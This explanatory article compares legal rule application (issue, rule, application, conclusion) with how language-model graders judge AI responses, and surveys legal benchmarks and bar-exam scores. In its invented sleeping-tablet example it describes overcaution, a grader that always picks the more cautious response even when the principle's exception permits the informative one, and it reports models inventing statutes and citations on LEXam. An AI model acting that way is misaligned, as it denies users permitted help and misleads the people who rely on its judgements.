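# How well language models apply legal rules to facts, and what this predicts about AI feedback models

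## What is rule application, and what does it have to do with AI feedback models?

Rule application is the part of legal reasoning in which someone works out, condition by condition, how a rule bears on a set of facts. Lawyers do this when they advise clients, and judges do it when they decide cases. Developers of AI systems now have language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text) do something similar. The developer gives a language model a written principle and some responses from an AI assistant, has the model judge how well the responses fit the principle, and trains the assistant on those judgements. A model used this way is called a feedback model. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its document of principles a constitution. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec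 Evals*, describe it as the guide to how the company wants its models to behave.

### The four steps

American law students learn to structure an argument in four parts: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for language models, illustrates the scheme with an invented lawsuit. Amy sues BusinessMart, a large manufacturer, in federal court. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas and has a factory in Florida. Its chief executive and board members work at its headquarters in California. The court has to decide where the company has its "principal place of business".

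A company's principal place of business can determine whether a federal court has the power to hear a case. Federal courts in the United States may hear many disputes under state law only if the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. This is called diversity jurisdiction. A company is a citizen of both the state that incorporated it and the state where it has its principal place of business. The example doesn't say where Amy lives, but suppose she lives in California. If BusinessMart's principal place of business is also in California, both are citizens of California, and she cannot bring the case to a federal court on this ground.

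*Issue spotting* means seeing which legal questions a set of facts raises. The BusinessMart exercise states the issue outright, but clients' stories rarely do. A lawyer could read Amy's complaint, argue well about whether BusinessMart wronged her, and still miss the question of jurisdiction.

*Rule recall* means stating the correct legal rule from memory. Here the rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), which held that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. Lower courts had called this place the company's "nerve center". It is normally the headquarters, provided the headquarters is the actual centre of control and not simply an office where the board holds its meetings.

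The Hertz case also shows how a different rule can change the answer when the facts stay the same. Two Californians had sued the car-rental company, whose leadership worked in New Jersey. The trial court followed the precedent then in force in its region and compared how much business Hertz did in each state. California had 273 of Hertz's 1,606 rental locations and was well ahead of the next state, so the court held that Hertz was a citizen of California. The Supreme Court replaced the test, and the same undisputed facts then pointed to New Jersey. A lawyer who remembered only the older test would probably put BusinessMart in Texas, even if the rest of her reasoning was sound.

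*Rule application* means explaining, condition by condition, how a rule bears on the facts. For BusinessMart, this takes two inferences. The first is that the chief executive and board members are the kind of high-level officers the Hertz rule is about. The second is that they direct the company from California, since they work there. The Texas sales and the Florida factory are irrelevant. The explanation has to rely on where the officers work. The answer "California, because the board meets there" would name the right state for a reason the Court had ruled out.

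An application can also be free of errors but leave out the reasoning. In another example from Guha and colleagues, Alice sells Bob her bike, and the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, governs the contract. An answer that restates the deal and concludes that the Code governs it contains no errors, but it doesn't explain that the Code applies because a bike is a good.

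*Rule conclusion* means stating the legal outcome, and testers score it without regard to the reasoning. A model can state the wrong outcome after sound reasoning, as when its argument leads to California and its last line says Texas. It can also apply the rule wrongly and still state the right outcome. Guha and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, a case in which Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. The model answered, correctly, that there was no diversity jurisdiction, because the sum was too small. That conclusion gets full credit even though the model also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, which is the opposite of the rule.

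### What a feedback model does

AI feedback models compare responses, a job that people used to do. To train an assistant, developers paid workers to compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. They used tens of thousands of these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives any response a score. They then trained the assistant by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error, to get higher scores. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept this method and the human comparisons for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they replaced the workers with a language model and a short list of principles.

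Their procedure runs as follows. The assistant receives a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, and produces two responses. The software picks one of 16 principles at random. The feedback model then receives the conversation, the principle, the two responses under the letters A and B, and the unfinished line "The answer is:", with a few worked examples in front. In the basic version it writes no explanation. The researchers read off the probability that it assigns to each letter as the next thing to write, and rescale the two so that they add up to one:

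label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The preference model learns from these labels, and the assistant learns from the preference model. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, without human labels.

In IRAC terms the label is a bare conclusion. Bai and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought version, in which the feedback model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which is much closer to an application. The written reasoning usually led to a clear choice of one letter, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the team had to force them into the range from 40 to 60 per cent to stop the assistant from learning extreme responses. In both versions the preference model receives only the number, so a verdict that is right for a bad reason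 produces the same label as one that is right for a good reason. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out over so many comparisons, but the assistant can be expected to learn a mistake that recurs whenever a certain kind of exception comes up.

Later methods vary more. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a reward model with access to the company's written safety policies supplies part of the training signal. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the grader assesses a single response rather than choosing between two. Its prompt presents the response with one item from a rubric (a list of separate criteria), and the grader returns its reasoning and a level on a scale.

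The documents have also changed. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said it had replaced a list of standalone principles with a long text that explains its reasons, and that it did not intend the text to be "a rigid legal document". Claude uses the text to make several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. In a talk at Yale Law School, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution but was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, contrasted a constitution as law, where the assistant keeps asking what the text requires, with a constitution as character, where training has given the assistant the values directly and it acts on them without looking anything up. He said Anthropic's approach is much more like the second.

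This might seem to spoil the comparison with legal work, but I think it does so less than it appears to.

The contrast is about the assistant, but Carlsmith also said that the more important use of a constitution is in creating and grading training data. A model that grades a response against a text has to work out what the text implies for that response, regardless of how the assistant later uses what it learns.

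### One judgement, taken through the steps

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a judge facing a new case with a model facing a new prompt. Both draw on patterns from the past, and both need values to choose between answers when those patterns support more than one. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) divides Constitutional AI into writing the rules, applying them and training on the results, and matches these steps to legislation, adjudication and enforcement. It classes the feedback model's choice between two responses as adjudication.

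Some of the principles even have the shape of a legal rule with a qualification. One of the 16 in Bai and colleagues tells the feedback model to choose the less harmful response, but to try to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". An invented principle with a sharper exception makes the steps easier to follow:

*Choose the response that does not state a dose of a prescription medicine, unless a doctor has prescribed the medicine for the person who will take it. In that case, choose the more informative response.*

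A user writes that she has not slept for three nights and that her mother has plenty of prescription sleeping tablets left over. She asks how many she should take. Response A recommends taking one tablet half an hour before bed and avoiding alcohol. Response B gives no number, refers her to a pharmacist, and offers some advice on getting to sleep.

The issue is whether either response states a dose of a prescription medicine and, if so, whether the exception covers this user. The prompt gives the rule. The application step checks each condition. The tablets are a prescription medicine, and only response A states a dose. A doctor prescribed the tablets for the mother, but the daughter will take them, so the exception does not apply. The conclusion is B.

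A feedback model can make errors similar to those in the BusinessMart case. It might match the word "prescribed" to the exception and pick A. It might also pick B only because B is more cautious, and the label would still be correct. Changing one fact exposes that shortcut. If the user asks how many tablets her *mother* should take, and response A gives the dose for the mother, the exception applies and A is the correct choice, but a model that always favours caution still picks B.

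| Step | Lawyer or judge | Feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Finds the legal questions that the facts raise | Works out whether the principle, or which part of it, bears on this exchange |
| Rule | Recalls the rule or looks it up | Usually has the principle in the prompt |
| Application | Matches the facts to the rule's conditions | Matches the request and the responses to the principle's conditions |
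| Conclusion | States the legal outcome | Picks a response or gives a score |

Rule recall matters much less for a feedback model, which has the principle in front of it. The model can still misread the principle but doesn't need to remember it, so the kind of error that would send BusinessMart to Texas mostly disappears. To the extent that a legal test depends on knowing the law, it is a poor guide to how well a model will give feedback.

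Issue spotting, on the other hand, matters more than the simple prompt suggests. Constitutional AI methods do not explicitly check whether a rule applies to the situation, as He and colleagues point out. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. If the random draw brought up their principle about toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, quite possibly neither response would be racist or sexist. The feedback model would still have to divide its probability between A and B, and the sensible label would be close to even. The grading instructions in *From Constitutions to Control* make some room for this. When a response contains no relevant evidence, the grader may write "no occasion" and give the level that covers such a case. If a developer supplies a long document instead of a single line, the feedback model has to find the few relevant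 passages in it.

Of the steps in legal reasoning, application carries over most directly to AI feedback models. Both tasks require picking out the relevant facts, testing them against each condition of a rule, and accounting for any exceptions. But a feedback model often compares two responses, while a court decides one case. The model's facts also come from a written conversation, with no witnesses or disputed evidence.

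Legal problems are convenient for studying rule application because many have answers that lawyers agree on, and lawyers can mark the steps separately. Agreed answers are harder to find for a principle about what a wise or friendly person would say, so it would be useful to know whether skill at applying legal rules predicts skill at applying such principles. It might do so in two ways, either of which could be true without the other. Models that do better on legal tests might also be more reliable feedback models, or the particular mistakes that models make with legal rules, such as dropping an exception, might recur when they judge AI responses.

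## How well do models perform each step of legal reasoning?

Guha and colleagues sorted the 162 tasks in LegalBench by the kind of reasoning each one requires. They called for contributions in August 2022 and vetted the submissions. Some tasks rework public datasets, some use data that legal scholars had coded by hand for earlier research, and contributors wrote the rest for LegalBench. Only 34 tasks test the four IRAC steps. Another 118 test interpretation, such as reading a clause to determine whether it lets one party inspect the other's accounts. The remaining ten are about legal argument, such as recognising that a sentence in a judgment defines a term.

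The team ran 20 models in 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best average in every category.

| Type of reasoning | Tasks | What the model has to do | GPT-4's score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue spotting | 17 | Say whether some facts raise a given kind of legal question | 82.9 |
| Rule recall | 5 | State a rule, or answer a question about one, from memory | 59.2 |
| Rule conclusion | 12 | State the outcome under a rule | 89.9 |
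| Rule application | The same 12 | Explain how the rule leads to the outcome | 82.2 without error, 79.7 with analysis |
| Interpretation | 118 | Extract or classify what a legal text provides | 75.2 |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Identify what a piece of legal argument does | 79.4 |

Most of these scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged so that a model gains nothing by always giving the more common answer.

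The issue-spotting tasks are narrower than the name suggests. In 16 of the 17, the model reads a post from an online legal advice forum and answers yes or no to a question about one area of law, whereas a lawyer with a new client has to identify the area herself. For example, one poster who lives on support from social services asks why the agency wants a year of bank records, and the model has to say whether the post concerns public benefits. Difficulty varied widely by subject. GPT-4 scored above 95 on immigration, traffic and estates but 70.6 on torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. The reliance on one forum may have affected the rankings, since GPT-3.5 beat Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, on 12 of the 16 forum tasks but lost to it on the other task, which is to judge whether a bill in the legislature is relevant to a particular company.

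Rule recall was GPT-4's weakest category, but a feedback model normally has its principle in the prompt. In a small experiment, Guha and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 some of the conclusion tasks twice, once with only the name of the rule and once with its content spelled out. The fuller prompt helped considerably on some tasks, including the one about sales contracts, but made little difference or did harm on others. They suggest that some sets of facts were too hard for the model even when the prompt stated the rule.

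### How a person graded the explanations

The simplest example of the grading is the sale of Alice's bike to Bob. The prompt defines goods as movable, tangible things and places contracts for services and real estate under the common law (law made by judges through their decisions) rather than the Uniform Commercial Code. The model has to say which body of law governs the sale and why.

Guha and colleagues grade three possible answers. The first applies the common law to the contract on the grounds that it governs all goods, which is incorrect because it misstates the rule. The second names the Code but omits that a bike is a good, so it counts as correct but without analysis. The best answer includes that inference, so it counts as both correct and containing analysis.

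A person with legal training graded the models' explanations on these two measures, using a guide that listed the inferences each case required. The error-free reasoning rate is the share of explanations with no mistakes in the rule, the facts, the outcome, the logic or the arithmetic. The other measure is the share of explanations that contain analysis. Both are needed because a model could get a perfect error-free rate by saying almost nothing. The grading covered only three models.

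| Model (2023) | Conclusion accuracy | Error-free reasoning rate | Explanations with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |

Some of the errors were crude, as when a model wrote that $50,000 is more than $75,000. In others, the model failed to connect the rule with the facts. For example, Claude-1 had to place "Trim", a name for nail clippers, in one of five trademark categories. It chose "suggestive", reasoning that the name hints at the product's purpose without describing it. That is the right test for a suggestive name, but "Trim" doesn't meet it, because the word describes what nail clippers do and is therefore descriptive.

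Missing analysis could be harder to notice. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. In one case, Kelly and Henry disputed whether he had negligently hit her with his car, and Kelly reported that a witness had told her Henry was on his phone. GPT-4 correctly called this hearsay and went through the definition in order, but never explained how being on his phone related to negligence, which is the link between the statement and the reason for offering it.

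Models had trouble with that condition about purpose across the whole hearsay task. GPT-4 got 97 per cent of the ordinary hearsay cases right. On 20 cases in which someone offered an out-of-court statement for another purpose, it got 45 per cent, slightly below chance, and GPT-3.5 got 25 per cent. In an invented example of such a case, a lawyer quotes a man who said "I am Napoleon" to show that he was confused. This is not hearsay, because the lawyer isn't trying to prove that the man was Napoleon. The scores would make sense if the models often identified an out-of-court statement but didn't check why it was offered. Twenty cases are too few for a firm estimate, and Guha and colleagues offer these breakdowns only as a source of intuition. Still, a model can evidently average 90 for conclusions and do very poorly on cases that depend on one particular condition.

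### Why the gap between conclusions and explanations is hard to read

All three models scored lower on error-free reasoning than on conclusions. For GPT-4 the difference was 7.7 points, and for the other two it was 18 or more. In principle this difference has an exact meaning. An explanation with the wrong outcome automatically fails the error-free test, so if one set of answers were marked both ways, then

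conclusion accuracy − error-free reasoning rate = share of answers with a right conclusion and at least one false step

On that reading, about 8% of GPT-4's answers would be right but have something wrong in the explanation. Such answers did occur, but we can't tell from the 2023 figures how often, because the figures come from different sets of answers.

For the explanations, the grader read only 30 cases from each of the six diversity jurisdiction tasks, which are half of the 12 tasks. A person judged the explanations, while a program compared the conclusions with an answer key and usually averaged the results across the possible answers, so that a rare "yes" counted as much as a common "no". The prompts for explanations also told the model to explain its answer, and the software usually cut the reply off at 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. Having to explain an answer may change it, and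 the limit could remove the analysis.

A change in wording alone could easily produce a gap of eight points. In another small experiment by Guha and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did better on four of five tasks, by up to 21 points, when the instructions were in plain English instead of technical legal language. The gaps for GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 are harder to dismiss, and all three gaps are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real difference.

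### The scores in 2026

The best models now do so well on LegalBench that it barely separates them, and the testing company Vals AI calls the benchmark largely saturated. On Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard, updated on October 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led 149 models with 88.56 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. These differences are smaller than the 0.33-point margin of error given in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). Scores have risen a lot since 2023, as GPT-3.5 has only 64.37, but most of the improvement had happened by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out. That model is only about a point and a half behind the leader.

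Vals AI reports that the best models score about 92 per cent on both issue spotting and conclusions, and that the top score on rhetorical understanding is 84 per cent. It lists rule application among the benchmark's six categories, but its written findings include no score for it and don't describe any marking of explanations. LegalBench's *Task organization* defines application as explaining one's reasoning in a way that shows the correct legal inferences. Guha and colleagues needed a trained reader to assess this, because an answer key is not enough. So the 88.56 per cent is best treated as excluding application. Models have probably improved at explaining too, but Vals AI gives no scores to compare with GPT-4's 82.2 and 79.7.

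The headline figure has other weaknesses as a measure of rule application. If every task counts equally, interpretation tasks make up nearly three quarters of it. Some of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions. One question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements, and the expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. A model that named Rule 5, on serving later papers, and mentioned Rule 4 only as an addition got no credit, although the question did not specify which notice it meant.

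Scores could also be too high, because a model that saw the answers in training can score well on the conclusions without working them out, and no one could tell from its accuracy score alone. Guha and colleagues warned in 2023 that some tasks might have leaked into the training data of the commercial models, whose developers had not disclosed what data they used. The benchmark has been public since then.

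### Scoring every step of the same case

LegalBench also tests most of the steps on different material. A model's issue-spotting score comes mainly from forum posts and its conclusion score largely from jurisdiction problems, so a difference between the two scores may be due entirely to the material. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that a law exam, by contrast, expects a student to perform all four steps on the same set of facts.

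micro1's *LegalReasonBench* does this with much more realistic work. Its 50 legal matters come with case files that run to a median of 116 pages, whereas the original LegalBench tasks avoided long documents because most models of the time could read only a few pages. Practising lawyers assembled the files and wrote a rubric for each assignment. The rubrics contain 2,236 criteria, of which 353 are penalties for mistakes such as misstating the record. Three model graders (language models that score another model's answer) vote on each criterion, and a separate panel assigned every criterion to an IRAC step.

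micro1 is a data vendor, and a company that sells expert-made data has a commercial interest in showing that current models still fall short. Neel Guha, LegalBench's lead author, makes the general point in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026): whoever runs a benchmark works under particular incentives and limitations.

The scores are percentages of the available points:

| Model | Issue | Rule | Application | Conclusion |
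|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.2 | 56.6 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 56.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0 | 52.1 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 63.6 | 51.1 | 44.4 | 42.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 49.7 | 47.2 | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.2 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 48.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.9 | 45.3 | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51.6 | 35.4 | 31.3 | 32.8 |

micro1 has since added overall results for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but its analysis by step covers these eight. All of them did better on issues than on rules or application. The gap between issues and application ranged from 7 to 25 points and was statistically clear for six models. The gap between issues and rules was clear for only four.

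This ordering supports limited conclusions. Issue criteria are only 7 per cent of the total, which is one reason the uncertainty is wide, and they may be easier to satisfy. A memorandum gets credit for naming the right question, while an application criterion may require a specific inference from a specific exhibit. Application and conclusion scores differ by at most about three and a half points, with Muse Spark slightly better on application, whereas the two weaker models in 2023 had double-digit gaps. The gap may be smaller here because a model is much less likely to guess the right conclusion in a legal memorandum than the answer to a yes-or-no question about jurisdiction, where a guess is right half the time.

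Models scored higher when they were given the law, especially at stating the rule. In 28 of the matters, the record contains the relevant law and the model may not search for more. In the other 22, the model has to do its own research. Rule scores were 26 to 38 points lower when models had to find the law, while application scores were only 11 to about 25 points lower. Claude Fable 5.1 stated the governing rule correctly about four times in five when the law was supplied and about two times in five when it wasn't. A feedback model's situation is much closer to having the law supplied, so the overall scores understate how well these models would do as feedback models.

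Models sometimes failed to apply the law even when it was in the file. One matter concerned a trial judge's refusal to tell the jury about a defence of justification. The record included case law requiring an appeal court to decide the question without deferring to the judge, but models applied a more deferential standard that courts often use for jury instructions. micro1's explanation is that they used the familiar standard without working out which one governed this ruling. A feedback model would make a similar mistake if it judged a response by the usual notion of harmlessness when the principle in the prompt set a different standard.

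The three highest-scoring models also triggered more penalties, about one in four each, compared with about one in eight for GPT-6 Astra. They also wrote longer answers. Gemini 4 Argon's median was about 10,600 words, compared with 5,800 for Astra. LegalBench's distinction between analysis and error applies here too, because a long memorandum can contain more of the required reasoning and also more false statements. The false statements may matter more for a feedback model, because it must give one verdict and can't earn credit by covering every possibility.

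No model met every criterion on any matter. Strict scoring lowers results on other tests too. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, updated in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.58 per cent with partial credit and 55.29 per cent when a single missed requirement failed the whole answer.

### Evidence from Chinese law

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the middle of the argument when models are tested on Chinese law. The researchers gave 24 models 850 questions and marked the answers against about 12,500 rubric items. Most of the questions require a case analysis, with separate marks for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes. Many of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested.

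One of the paper's examples involves a couple who divorced on paper, went on living together, and then disputed a lottery prize and some compensation for a home. A grader without a detailed rubric gave the model's answer 76.5 points out of 80. With the rubric, the same answer got 49. It kept all ten points for its conclusion, but lost points because it left out why the couple divorced (to qualify to buy a home while keeping their public rental), considered fraud but not serious misunderstanding when discussing a receipt, and missed most of the relevant statutes.

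All 24 models scored higher on conclusions than on reasoning. The gap ranged from under 4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20 for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest reasoning score, 65.5, and scored 69.8 on conclusions. The models did best at stating the facts and worst at citing statutes. This is better evidence than the 2023 comparison in one respect, because the conclusion and reasoning scores come from the same answers. But the rubric gives credit for reasoning only if the steps are in the correct logical order, and Shi and colleagues report that requiring an order lowered the reasoning scores of top models by 6 to 8 per cent or more. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the order of the steps rather than their substance. The grader was also a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which graded its own answers as well as those of the other models. On case analysis,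 its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.81, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

Shi and colleagues then looked at low-scoring answers from six leading models. All six misclassified legal relationships, omitted key facts, put steps in the wrong order and missed central statutes. Five skipped steps or made logical leaps. Five applied a general provision where a more specific one governed, or the reverse, which is the error most relevant to principles with exceptions. The analysis records only whether each model made each kind of error, not how often.

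The Chinese results make it less likely that the weakness in reasoning is peculiar to American law, which dominates both LegalBench and LegalReasonBench. They do little to address the other limitation these tests share, their reliance on answers that experts have settled in advance. LegalBench includes only questions with an objectively correct answer. Guha (2026), in *LegalBench2*, describes this as the usual approach in the field, also found in LEXam, a benchmark of law-school exams. He argues that in much legal work one answer is better than another without either being right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which is better. His new benchmark is meant to measure that kind of judgement.

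## What do bar-exam and law-school exam scores show?

Because people also take law exams, exam scores seem to allow a direct comparison between models and lawyers, which most legal benchmarks lack. The result depends heavily on which people the model is compared with and which part of the exam is used. The best-known example is GPT-4's score on the American bar exam.

### What the Uniform Bar Exam tests

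Many American states use the Uniform Bar Exam to license new lawyers. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) coordinates it, and each state sets its own pass mark. Texas requires 270 out of 400 points, according to the Texas Board of Law Examiners' *Scoring and Weighting the Texas Bar Exam (UBE)*, which also gives the weights in the table. The formats in the table come from *MBE vs. UBE®*, a guide by the test-preparation company Kaplan.

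| Part | Weight | Format | Steps it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50% | 200 questions in six hours | Recall and application, though only the chosen letter counts |
| Essays | 30% | Six essays of 30 minutes each | All four steps, with the law from memory |
| Performance test | 20% | Two tasks of 90 minutes each, with a file and a library | Application, with the law supplied |

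The performance test is the part most like a feedback model's work, because candidates have the law in front of them.

The multiple-choice questions test recall, application and the ability to rule out options. In an invented example, a bike dealer signs a letter offering to sell Bob a bike for $900 and promising to keep the offer open for ten days. On the third day, before Bob has replied, the dealer tells him the offer is withdrawn. On the fifth day, Bob accepts. Do they have a contract?

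- A. Yes, because the dealer promised in a signed letter to keep the offer open.
- B. Yes, because nobody can withdraw an offer once the other side has received it.
- C. No, because Bob paid nothing for the promise to keep the offer open.
- D. No, because people may withdraw an offer at any time before the other side accepts it.

The answer is A. Under general contract law the dealer could have withdrawn the offer, but under the Uniform Commercial Code a merchant's signed promise to keep an offer for goods open is binding for up to three months, even if nobody paid for it. A candidate who knows this rule can check its conditions one by one, but one who has never heard of it can still reach A by noticing that B is implausibly broad and that C and D can't both be right because they rest on the same general rule.

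The score does not distinguish these two candidates. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) tested two small Llama models, made by Meta. The models had to explain every answer, but only the letter they chose counted, as in the real exam. Before any extra training, both models also tended to favour certain letters.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In 2023 Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues reported that GPT-4 had passed the Uniform Bar Exam with a score near the 90th percentile, and OpenAI published a similar figure. Martinez (2024) found this odd because GPT-4 had gained about 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam, but only 40 on the admission test for American law schools. It had gained none on a general writing test, although half of the bar exam is written.

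In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martinez traced GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking to score tables from the February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most candidates take the exam in July, and many February candidates have already failed once and score well below the usual average. Martinez also compared the same score with those of other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
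|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | Near 90th | – | – |
| July candidates | About 68th | – | About 48th (essays) |
| People who passed | About 45th | About 69th | About 15th |

The last row matches the passage from Martinez that EDRM's *Bar Battle of the Bots* (2025) quotes.

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it can change a great deal while the score stays the same. GPT-4 passed, which means that it beat everyone who failed. Its percentile in a whole group is therefore

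share who failed + share who passed × percentile among those who passed

Much of a high percentile on the bar exam can come from outscoring people who failed. Suppose 58 of every 100 candidates pass, and GPT-4 outscores 45 per cent of those who pass. It then beats the 42 who failed and about 26 who passed, which puts it at about the 68th percentile. If only 25 of every 100 pass, as might happen when many are retaking the exam, the same calculation puts it at about the 86th. These pass rates are invented, and the people who pass in February may also differ from those who pass in July.

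The right comparison group depends on the question. If the question is whether GPT-4 wrote like a practising lawyer, the natural comparison is with people who passed, and the most relevant figure is the 15th percentile on the written parts. However, Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* explains that Martinez reproduced the multiple-choice score but criticised the original marking of the written parts, because the researchers hadn't used the examiners' official guidelines. Marks for legal essays also vary among experts. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a test in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks agreed with the others' at 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

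The written percentile combines the essays with the performance test, which is the more serious problem for predicting how feedback models will do. GPT-4 may have lost marks by misremembering law in the essays or by misapplying the law supplied in the performance test, and the percentile doesn't show which.

### Bar-exam scores since GPT-4

Newer models do very well on the multiple-choice part. In Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (March 2026), ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5 and 93.5 per cent of 200 questions correctly. By comparison, Fernandes and colleagues use 67.5 per cent as the human baseline for a practice exam.

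Descrybe published these figures to launch a legal product that competes with the three general models. It had little reason to inflate their scores, so the high scores are fairly believable. Descrybe also scored the reasoning and ranked all three models below its own product. That ranking is less believable because it helps Descrybe sell the product.

Scores on the written parts are harder to track over time, and developers now tend to use other tests. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the report on a model from Thomson Reuters, compares ten models on ten kinds of legal task, none of which is a bar exam. The models' scores vary less on LegalBench (76.8 to 84.3) than on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (55.5 to 86.9).

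Future bar-exam scores may not be comparable with GPT-4's because the exam is changing. In July 2026, ten jurisdictions gave a new version, the NextGen exam, while 44 still gave the older one (NCBE, 2026).

### LEXam: long answers to law-school questions

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests much more of the written reasoning. It has 7,537 questions in English and German, drawn from 340 exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich from 2016 to 2023. Of these questions, 2,841 are open and 4,696 are multiple choice. Most concern Swiss law, and the rest cover international law or general subjects such as legal history.

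Each open question comes with a professor's reference answer and guidance on the reasoning an answer should contain. In one example, A and B live in Switzerland and C lives in France. They sign a contract that sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the question is whether Switzerland's private international law statute applies to the validity of the arbitration clause.

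According to the guidance, the statute applies only if the arbitration has its seat in Switzerland and at least one party lives abroad. The first condition is doubtful because the clause names a country but no particular place. As for the second, C lives abroad but isn't part of this dispute. Switzerland's highest court looks at the parties to the proceedings, not at everyone who signed the contract, so in that court's view the statute doesn't apply. This reading is disputed, according to the guidance.

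A model answered that the statute did apply. It relied on a different article and explained which country's law governs the clause, a related question that the examiner had not asked. Its answer scored 0.2 out of 1. Fan and colleagues saw this mistake often. They also report invented statutes and court decisions, inaccurate paraphrases of real ones, and confident conclusions with little reasoning.

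#### How the researchers checked the graders

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each grade every answer by comparing it with the professor's and giving it a score from 0 to 1. The final score is the lowest of the three. Two researchers with doctoral-level training in law wrote the grading instructions and revised them after a pilot. The instructions require the graders to penalise invented citations and to accept either conclusion where the professor's notes allow both.

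To validate this, three legal experts from the research team independently marked the same 50 answers out of 10. Their marks correlated at 0.70 on average, and any two experts typically differed by almost two points. The researchers then compared each expert's marks and the graders' marks with the average of the other two experts' marks. The graders were closer to that average than the expert on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons.

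That is a good result, but experts who disagree this much are not very hard to beat. Fan and colleagues also tried a dummy grader that gave every answer 3 out of 10, and it did as well as an expert about half the time. The test shows that the model graders stay close to the middle of expert opinion, but not that they notice each false step. Their single score also doesn't separate issue spotting from recall or application.

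GPT-5 got the highest score on the open questions, 70.2 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 62.9. GPT-4o got 56.9. The order at the top depends on the grader. When GPT-4o was the only grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four points higher than GPT-5. Scores were lower on Swiss law than on international or general subjects, which suggests that the models lost some points through gaps in knowledge, though language may also be a factor because most of the Swiss questions are in German.

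### What happens with more options

Fan and colleagues also gave seven models 385 multiple-choice questions, each in versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. Each question has five statements about the law, which stay the same in every version. Each option is a combination of these statements, such as "only statements 1 and 4 are correct".

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
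|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 |
| Blind guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Every model lost at least 20 points between 4 and 16 options. Fan and colleagues think this points to guessing and to a reliance on misleading cues. Blind guessing, however, can explain only part of it. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, then

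score = share known + (1 − share known) / number of options

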